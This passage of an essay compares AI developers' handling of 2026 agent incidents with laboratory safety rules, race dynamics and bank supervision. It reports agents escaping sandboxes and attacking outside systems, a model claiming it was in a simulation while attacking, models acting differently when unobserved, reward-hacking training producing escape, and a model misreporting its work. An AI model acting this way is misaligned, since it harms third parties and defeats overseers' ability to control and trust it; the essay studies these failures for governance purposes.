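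Laboratories also assume that a test predicts what will happen in use. A few milligrams of explosive struck by a hammer behave as that explosive does anywhere, but a model's behaviour depends partly on the evidence it has about where it is. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that a later model might behave well because it had learned to avoid detection. Mythos 5, by contrast, wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, with the record edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In later questioning, it was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

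This makes it hard to check whether a newer model is safer. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped in a real one.

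Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar surprise, in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew the model, replayed some of the bad cases with new monitoring in place, and then restored limited access. Replaying known failures is a sensible condition for restarting, but it cannot reveal failures that nobody has seen.

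Finally, a laboratory's stop-work rule relies on the fact that turning off the heat stops many chemical reactions. Ending a test run does stop the agent, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere, but the agent's work outside the sandbox remains. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert and then had to work with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. One agent had left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. Biologists, who decontaminate a room after a spill, are a better model here than chemists, because a proper stop also requires cancelling stolen credentials, warning outsiders and removing anything another agent could use.

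### Were these ordinary security failures?

A sceptic can explain most of this without a new category of hazard. Anthropic and AISI had left their agents connected to the internet. Outsiders had been careless too. Some Hugging Face users' credentials were exposed on the public internet, and a customer of Modal, whose service the agents also used, had left an entrance open to anyone, according to a statement by Modal's technology chief quoted by Willison (2026). Programs have been doing things their makers didn't intend for decades. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet far faster than he had planned.

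The agents were also doing roughly what they had been told, since a hacking exercise instructs them to break into something. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Genies in folklore grant wishes literally, and the wishers regret their wording.

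Anthropic at first took much the same view. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now also blames the models for reading the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and for being reckless in pursuit of a task. It still maintains that neither is a new kind of fault and that proper isolation would have prevented all four break-ins.

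The sceptic is right about how the harm got out, and closing the connection does come first. But even if the problem is ordinary computer security, it differs from ordinary laboratory safety. Security specialists have always planned for an opponent who looks for gaps, whereas the Department of Energy's hazard grading excludes deliberate harm. A team testing a hacking agent can't exclude it, because the agent itself may look for gaps.

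Evidence could settle the dispute over whether the models themselves contribute to the problem. If only the isolation and instructions are at fault, two equally able models with the same open connection should overstep equally often, and clear limits should stop both. If training contributes, their rates should differ.

The evidence so far is mixed:

- In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 35. The other five models took none in 44. This suggests that the model matters, but most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and weaker models may simply have lacked the skill.
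- Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible within the rules, which supports the sceptic. Agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.
- When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 clues that its attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often, as the sceptic would predict. Mythos 5 hardly changed when Anthropic made it clearer that its targets were real.
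- Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies, which it had not done to the same degree before that training. Only the training had changed, so this is the best evidence against the sceptic, though it comes from the developer and from simulations.

A better experiment would use models of similar ability, tasks that can be solved within the rules, limits stated as instructions, and targets that look real to the model but belong to the testers. If the violations disappeared, better engineering and clearer instructions would be enough. If agents kept crossing limits they had acknowledged in writing, developers would have to treat the model's tendencies as part of the hazard.

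Investigators also need more access to past incidents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst independently investigated, The Decoder reports. The three people who examined the Hugging Face case spent a total of six days working at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, as copied in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Much remains to be studied, since by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

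## Commercial competition and the power to stop work

OpenAI decided for itself when its training was safe to resume. In dangerous laboratory work, someone outside the laboratory can more often refuse permission, withhold money or order a halt. This outside power matters most when stopping is expensive, as it is for a company whose rival keeps going.

### Who can refuse a laboratory

The Department of Energy owns and funds the national laboratories that contractors run, and it sets their rules. A contractor that disappoints the department can lose money or the contract. In 2004 the University of California was running Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. That July, staff reported two disks of classified data missing, and a laser injured a student's eye. The laboratory's director halted almost all work. The department cut the university's management fee for the year by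 about two-thirds, and in 2006 a new company, with the university as one of several partners, took over the laboratory.

University research has no commercial owner, but the federal government can stop the parts it funds or registers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The federal office that protects human subjects suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people, then lifted the suspension five days later with conditions. In 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M University to stop its work on select agents after the university failed to report that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

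These powers have gaps, and they did not cover the explosives work at Texas Tech. Still, a virologist who wants to run a dangerous experiment usually has to persuade someone who gains nothing from it.

Some virologists resent how much less regulated AI companies are than their own laboratories. Angela Rasmussen's satirical essay *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as leaks of new viruses from competing laboratories. In her telling, an ordinary person wants an investigation after the first leak. After more leaks, and boasts from the laboratories about how dangerous their viruses are, the person wants outside oversight and an end to self-regulation. Virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and Rasmussen says that they "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

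She is right that the rules exist, but they did not prevent the SARS escapes in Beijing or the shipments of live anthrax from Dugway, so outside authority does not guarantee safety. Her satire is also unfair in one respect, because its laboratories do nothing to improve biosafety after their leaks, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their containment. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own remedies and judged for themselves whether those were enough.

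### A company that sets its own limits

A frontier developer writes its own capability thresholds and can rewrite them. It also runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and chooses the safeguards. Outside testers such as METR can criticise the result but cannot forbid the next training run.

The law limits this freedom only a little. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The European Commission has a stronger power to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. This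 power mainly concerns models on the market, so it would not have stopped a test of a model that nobody planned to sell.

A national laboratory's contractor can also ask for looser rules, and laboratory leaders had a say in the 2026 cuts to the department's directives. But the contractor needs the department's approval, whereas an AI company can loosen its rules on its own.

### A race between two firms

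Self-regulation might still work if careful companies did well. A small example with invented numbers shows why they may not.

Two firms compete for a market worth 100. If both are cautious, or both rush, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. Each firm that rushes also makes a disaster more likely, at an average cost of 10 to each firm. If only one firm rushes, it ends up with 80 − 10 = 70 and its rival with 20 − 10 = 10. If both rush, each ends up with 50 − 20 = 30.

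| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, can each be cautious or rush. If B is cautious, A gets 50 by being cautious and 70 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 10 by being cautious and 30 by rushing. Either way A gains 20 by rushing. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by being cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is reckless or stupid.

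A firm that rushes gains 20 because it wins 30 more of the market but loses 10 in expected disaster. Rushing also raises the rival's expected loss from disaster by 10, which the rushing firm has no financial reason to count. The table doesn't include harm to the public.

A penalty makes caution the better choice if a rushing firm expects to pay more than 20. With an expected penalty of 25, rushing against a cautious rival earns 45, less than the 50 from caution, and rushing against a rushing rival earns 5, less than the 10 from caution. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch one rushing firm in ten, the fine has to exceed 200, twice the value of the whole market. Better inspection can therefore do more than a bigger fine, which a company might be unable to pay.

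A sponsor that pays each firm 50 whatever its pace also makes caution the better choice. With no market to split, rushing earns nothing extra and still raises the risk of disaster. A firm that rushes gets 40 instead of 50 if its rival is cautious, and 30 instead of 40 if its rival also rushes. The sponsor's money has to replace market income. If each firm received 50 on top of its market share, rushing would still bring 20 more than caution. A national laboratory is close to the sponsored case because it has no market share to win.

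Either of two other changes would make caution the better choice without a regulator or a sponsor. The first is a higher risk of loss. If each firm that rushed added more than 30 to both firms' expected losses from disaster, rushing would no longer be worthwhile. People who trust AI companies to regulate themselves are often assuming that disaster would hurt the companies this badly. The second is repeated competition, which can help if each firm responds to a rush by rushing in every later round. A firm that rushes first then gets 70 once and 30 in every later round, instead of 50 every time. Caution is the better choice if the firm values each round more than half as much as the one before it. This only works if neither firm can rush in secret.

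A richer version, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. In the repeated game, firms need to see each other's pace to keep a bargain, but information about rivals may do harm when there is no bargain to enforce.

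Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that firms are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, when they share the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, and when a firm loses little by being the only one to cooperate. These conditions can change, so an industry need not stay in the trap.

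Safety does not always slow a firm down, although every such model assumes it does. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants one that stays within its instructions, so a developer may sell more by making the agent safer. The race is worst where a precaution protects people who aren't customers, such as Hugging Face's users.

### Evidence that pressure changes decisions

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment to stop work. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training whenever the safeguards required for a model's abilities were not in place. The new version dropped this commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The ambiguity of Anthropic's preset levels was also a reason for the change, but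 the exception for lacking a lead is about competition.

The example shows how a sensible company could arrive at that exception. If firm B is rushing, a pause takes firm A from 30 to 10 and raises B from 30 to 70. The pause makes disaster less likely, but the market passes to the less careful firm. Defenders of the rewrite can reasonably ask whom such a sacrifice helps. But a promise to pause was useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, and might have done so without any promise.

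David Robinson described the same pressure at OpenAI in an October essay for The Atlantic. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He criticised its reliance on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wanted the kind of redundancy and slow planning found at nuclear plants and busy airports, where one person's mistake does not lead to disaster.

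Robinson is a single witness who left unhappy. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. But Robinson's job was to write down what the company knew about a model's safety before each launch, which gave him a good view of how launch dates affected that work.

More staff have since voiced similar worries. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Fears about what executives will do are weaker evidence than decisions they have made, but they do suggest that many staff at these companies do not expect a safety objection to prevail by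 itself.

Large financial commitments make it harder for a developer to stop work. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft and announced a $50 billion plan to build American data centres with Fluidstack. Both commitments came a year before it sold shares to the public. A company that has promised to pay for so much computing needs its revenue to grow, and a long pause would delay the new models that bring in customers while the payments were still due.

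Anthropic held its share offering in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading on 24 November, the day Axios published the staff's warnings. Shares fall for many reasons, and one morning's price can't show that investors punish caution. But Anthropic's managers now have a share price to protect when they consider pausing work.

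### Evidence that companies will stop anyway

In the two-firm example nobody ever pauses. In 2026 both leading companies did, several times.

| What the company held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one kind of training on its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | It also restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
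| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: its riskier training | Several weeks in summer | It resumed the training |
| Anthropic: one stage of pretraining, the initial training on text and code | Length not announced | Anthropic confirmed the delay on 24 November |

These stops involved some sacrifice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was moving resources into safety as well as pausing. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the weeks of work OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) rose by 77 per cent between January and September, with much of the growth after the Hugging Face attack. This was the largest increase of any major research area in absolute terms. The figure is OpenAI's own and measures effort,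 so it can't show that the models became safer.

The September pause also benefited others. While trying to break out of their sandboxes, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. The Straits Times reports that corrected versions have since been released.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will delay a defective model, even one that is almost ready to sell. It looks like the best evidence of restraint, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company would hold back a model that customers loved and that put other people at risk. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short at staying within the scope of its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Those are safety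 problems, but they also give customers a reason to reject the product. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

By late November OpenAI was releasing models at a normal commercial pace. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after the company scrapped its predecessor and days before Anthropic's share offering. OpenAI advertised that Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. According to the Brazilian report *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), GPT-6.2 Sol came out the same day as Astra, and a version for everyday conversation followed on 23 November. Neither company had announced a general halt.

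The pauses followed accidents, which raise the loss a firm expects to suffer from a disaster. An attack on another company's servers brings investigators, possible lawsuits and worried customers. In the example, a firm stops rushing once its own expected loss exceeds 30. The 2026 pauses are therefore as consistent with a firm responding to its own losses as with one that puts safety first. They also lasted days or weeks, while the explosives programme that included Texas Tech stopped for months. A pause of 11 days probably loses a company little ground to its rivals, so it is a weak test of whether the company puts safety first.

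Withholding a model from the public does not necessarily slow the race either. Mills's sources described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this could still use its best model to help build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Calls for a common limit

The companies' leaders have said publicly that they would rather slow down together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators may make development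 safer, but slowing it would require the companies to coordinate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay on 22 November. He asked developers to agree on a common capability ceiling and not to exceed it until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). They would have to settle how to measure progress and what a developer must demonstrate before exceeding the ceiling.

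One of Pachocki's suggested measures is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually report its logarithm, the cross-entropy loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4 between 2.5. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, equivalent to about two options, but he doesn't know what they would be. That range is an extrapolation, and he does not propose it as the ceiling.

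A developer can calculate perplexity early, and a model has little opportunity to cheat on it, which are advantages over capability tests. But companies use different data, so their figures aren't comparable unless everybody measures on the same text. Like a count of computing power, perplexity misses any ability that a developer adds to the model later. Pachocki therefore wants several measures combined, along with common standards for evaluation and openness.

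In the two-firm example, his ceiling is an agreement that both firms will stay cautious, which gives each firm 50. Each could still gain 20 by secretly breaking the agreement, so it needs inspection that every party trusts. It may also need legal protection, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The Department of Energy has neither problem with its laboratories, because it can order two of them to stop on the same day and send its own people to check.

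### Laboratories race too

Laboratories face competition too. The US government founded the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. University scientists compete to publish first, since the second person to make a discovery rarely gets credit for it. Sponsors can also create time pressure. Congress has required the Department of Energy to be able to make 80 plutonium cores for nuclear weapons a year by 2030, some of them at Los Alamos. The department that must meet this deadline also writes the laboratory's safety rules.

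An accident at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a particle physics laboratory that Stanford University runs for the department, shows how this pressure can affect safety. On 11 October 2004, a subcontractor's electrician was installing a circuit breaker in a live 480-volt panel when an electrical arc burned him severely. Switching off the panel first would have removed the danger. The department's investigators concluded that the laboratory had come to accept unsafe conditions as normal, and they linked this to its emphasis on scientific results as a way to win funding and compete with other laboratories. A Japanese laboratory was running a very similar experiment at the time.

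Public money removes the pressure to hurry only if it doesn't depend on speed. In the example, a firm loses 10 by rushing when a sponsor pays 50 whatever the pace. The incentive to rush returns if the sponsor adds a bonus of more than 10 for finishing early, or if a laboratory believes that next year's budget depends on beating its rival.

A sponsored laboratory can survive a long stop better than a company can. Stanford's collider was due to restart in the autumn of 2004 but did not run again until the following spring, while a competing collider in Japan kept collecting data. The laboratory lost ground in a race it cared about, but the Department of Energy kept funding it.

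The halt at Los Alamos that year was larger. Work resumed in stages, and the last of it restarted early in 2005. GAO later reported that nobody could establish the full cost. The laboratory estimated it at about $120 million, and the department's nuclear weapons agency at about $370 million. Federal budgets absorbed the loss. The laboratory's most important programmes were delayed but recovered, and no competitor took their place in the meantime.

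Someone who doesn't bear the losses from a halt may impose a wider one than the hazard requires. Many staff at Los Alamos thought from the start that the laboratory's shutdown was far too broad. Investigators eventually concluded that its missing disks had never existed and that somebody had only created inventory labels for them. The director resigned in 2005.

An AI developer that stopped training for half a year could still sell its existing models, so it would not be idle in the way Los Alamos was. But it would still owe for the computing capacity it had reserved, customers could move to a rival that released something better, and no sponsor would cover the loss. A government could avoid most of that loss by stopping every serious competitor at once, since in the example two cautious firms each do better than two fast ones and neither needs compensation. The order would have to reach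 developers in other countries too, or the firms that obeyed it would be like the cautious firm that ends up with 10.

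## The bank model: independent risk functions, auditors and resident examiners

Governments already have this kind of power over banks. A supervisor can order a bank to correct a fault, restrict its business or close it, and can make the same demands of its rivals. Banks also resemble AI developers in ways that laboratories don't. They sell to the public, compete hard and bring out new products quickly, and a bank's failure can hurt people who never had an account there. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, millions of people who had never dealt with a failed lender lost their jobs.

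### How a large bank governs risk

The three lines model divides responsibility among business staff, risk staff and auditors. Jonas Schuett of GovAI, a research centre, sets out the current version in Schuett (2022), *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*:

- *First line: the business.* The people who sell loans and other products also manage the risks of what they sell.
- *Second line: risk management and compliance.* Specialists advise the business staff, and also monitor them and challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer usually leads them.
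- *Third line: internal audit.* Auditors who do neither of these jobs check whether the bank's risk management works, and report to the board of directors.

Suppose a loan officer wants to lend $50 million to a property company. She and her manager judge whether the company can repay, and they are responsible for the loan if it can't. The risk department can question her figures, and it can block the loan if it would push the bank's total property lending over the cap the department has set. A year later the auditors check a sample of loans to see whether the risk department enforced its cap, and they report to the board.

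The model appeared around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88 per cent said their organisations used it, including 96 per cent of those at financial institutions.

Banks also check their statistical models, which are usually much simpler than an AI developer's. A bank might use one to predict how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of many large banks, issued guidance on such models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April but kept its central idea, "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them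 fixed. These validators examine how the model works, compare its output with what actually happens and keep watching it in use. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default this year and 320 do, the bank needs to find out whether the model is faulty or the economy has changed.

Some loans go bad anyway, so regulators require banks to hold *capital*, which is funding that belongs to the bank's owners and need not be repaid. A bank with loans and other assets worth 100 might fund 92 with deposits and 8 with capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the owners lose 5 and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the capital is gone and the bank is 2 short of what it owes its depositors. The required capital depends on what the bank owns. An ordinary business loan typically counts in full toward the total used to set the requirement, while a government bond counts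 for little or nothing because governments seldom default.

In a *stress test*, a supervisor or the bank itself calculates how the bank would fare in an imagined disaster, such as a deep recession in which house prices collapse. If the bank would have too little capital left, it may have to raise more or pay its shareholders less.

Government examiners enforce these rules through close supervision. At some of the largest American banks, resident examiners work on site all year. For most other banks with at least $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve appoints a dedicated team that meets the managers regularly and reads the bank's internal risk reports. The Federal Reserve also runs the same examination at several banks to compare them. An examiner who finds a fault issues a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The team rates the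 bank each year, and a deficient rating normally leads to an enforcement action.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Resident examiners could also oversee companies whose hazards are not financial. They need a legal right to enter the company, read its records and insist on corrections, and a legislature can create that right. No AI developer has examiners with these powers. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a bank examiner can issue a finding without the bank's permission. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, while Silicon Valley Bank, a bank of middling importance, had 15 full-time examiners when it failed.

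The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review of that failure explains that supervisors normally keep what they learn confidential. An AI developer with valuable training methods would want the same assurance before opening its records. But confidentiality also means the public may hear about a weakness only after something has gone wrong.

Examining several firms in the same way is also useful when they are racing each other, because a developer that knows its rivals face the same tests has less reason to fear that being cautious will lose it the market. The examinations could also provide the inspection that Pachocki's common ceiling would need.

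Effective challenge also transfers, as long as safety staff have the expertise, independence and standing it requires. Texas Tech's safety office had expertise and some independence, but not the standing to make a professor fix anything.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder. A developer can check a forecast that its filter will block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, because users make such requests all the time. But until a catastrophe happens, it cannot check a forecast that a model will not cause one, and years without a catastrophe provide little evidence. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 50 each year, ten years would still pass without one about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

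Bank regulators have run into a similar difficulty with AI. The new Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance, and its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) promised to ask for comments on banks' use of these systems. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing them. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough for systems that change often or answer the same question differently each time. Banks' most developed method of checking models is therefore weakest for the kind that AI developers make. The framework suggests restricting what an agent may do and how fast, and having a way to shut it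 down. It also warns that human reviewers need the knowledge and authority to reject an agent's actions, since clicking a button to approve them may not be real oversight. The framework creates no new enforceable standards.

Capital requirements are the part of the bank model that transfers worst to AI developers. They work for banks because losses are in money, long records of defaults help regulators judge how much capital is enough, and the owners' funds can usually cover the loss. A developer could set money aside for ordinary damage, such as the cost of cleaning up another company's servers, and some records of such damage are building up. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021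 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps.

There is no such record for catastrophes, and no company could hold a large enough reserve. If a disease designed with a model's help killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, and paying them would not bring anyone back. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested. A company worth $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether its disaster costs the public $200 billion or $20 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its own value.

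Stress tests can be useful even without capital. A developer could assume that a thief has its model weights, or that agents have left their sandbox, and measure how long its staff take to notice, stop the work and warn outsiders. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A supervisor could set a limit in hours and require the developer to meet it in a drill before running its next dangerous test. The drill could not show how much harm the model might do before the company responded.

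### Silicon Valley Bank

Banks can fail even with all of these controls in place. Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the *Key Takeaways* of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure.

Most of the bank's deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds were unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent a year on $100 is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4 per cent. The capital rules required banks to hold little capital against such bonds and let a bank of this size ignore most losses on bonds it had not sold. In October 2022, five months before the bank failed, examiners gave its capital their highest rating.

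On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of its bonds and other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* estimates that the two sums together made up about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. In the 2008 crisis, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

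| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises the size at which a bank gets closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| February 2021 | Silicon Valley Bank passes $100 billion |
| May 2021 | Examiners rate its management satisfactory |
| November 2021 | A new team finds six faults in how it plans for withdrawals; supervisors consider lowering its governance rating and decide to gather more evidence |
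| May 2022 | Examiners find its board oversight, risk management and internal audit inadequate |
| July 2022 | It starts to fail its own stress tests for large withdrawals |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade it for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They formally demand better measurement of interest-rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | California closes the bank while an enforcement memorandum is still in draft |

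All three lines were weak. Top managers' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that the bank had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022, while a committee of senior risk staff filled in. Examiners found that the internal auditors did not challenge managers enough or give the board timely reports. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise concluded that managers had emphasised growth without building the controls that growth required.

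The bank's handling of its own limits should worry anyone who relies on an AI developer's capability thresholds. After the bank exceeded a limit on interest-rate risk, its managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there. When it failed its withdrawal tests, they adopted less conservative assumptions. Both changes improved the measurements without reducing the risk. An AI developer that redefined a threshold as its model approached it would be doing the same thing, and California's law would not necessarily prevent this.

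Supervisors were slow partly because the rules changed so abruptly at $100 billion in assets. The bank had about eight examiners below that threshold and was due to have 20 above it, but the Federal Reserve began to assemble the larger team only after the bank had crossed it. Senior officials had not wanted examiners to apply big-bank standards early. The new team then hesitated to contradict a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old. Across the Federal Reserve, supervisory staff fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37 per cent.

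Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting the enforcement memorandum, and the bank run lasted two days. AI companies change faster than banks do. OpenAI took less than two months to replace a model it had scrapped, so a memorandum that took seven months might concern a model the company no longer sold. AI supervisors would have one advantage, since they could have a team in place before a developer crosses a legal threshold that depends on planned computing power.

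A witness whose testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published argued that the examiners were "plenty assertive", but about procedures and minor risks instead of the ones that sank the bank. The faults the bank had yet to correct partly support him. Of 31 open findings, about three times as many as at similar banks, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security, and seven dealt directly with withdrawals or interest rates. But six of those seven dated from November 2021, 16 months before the run, so examiners had seen one of the two fatal weaknesses and failed to get it fixed.

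The Federal Reserve's account is limited because its staff wrote it with hindsight, in under seven weeks, and were partly judging their colleagues' work. The Federal Reserve has since started another review, described in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, because it considers the earlier one rushed and narrow. A July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) questions whether the new review is a waste of public money.

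Regulators have since moved towards the critics' position. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement and Supervisory* describes changes meant to focus examiners on faults that materially affect a bank's soundness or legal compliance. Examiners at an AI developer would also be tempted to pursue minor faults, because noticing a missing form is much easier than judging whether an agent could escape its sandbox.

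### Does the three lines model work?

Schuett collects the main criticisms of the model. Business staff often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Risk staff may be too close to the people they oversee, or know too little to argue with them. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, who studied the model's use in finance, report the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

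Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them. The automated monitor that accepted Mythos 5's own account of its attack had the same weakness. Risk staff at an AI developer should therefore be able to read the logs themselves instead of relying on a team's summary.

Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. He treats its popularity as weak evidence in its favour and past banking scandals as weak evidence against it, since the banks involved may have applied it badly. The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may not reflect actual risk.

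### How much of it AI developers have adopted

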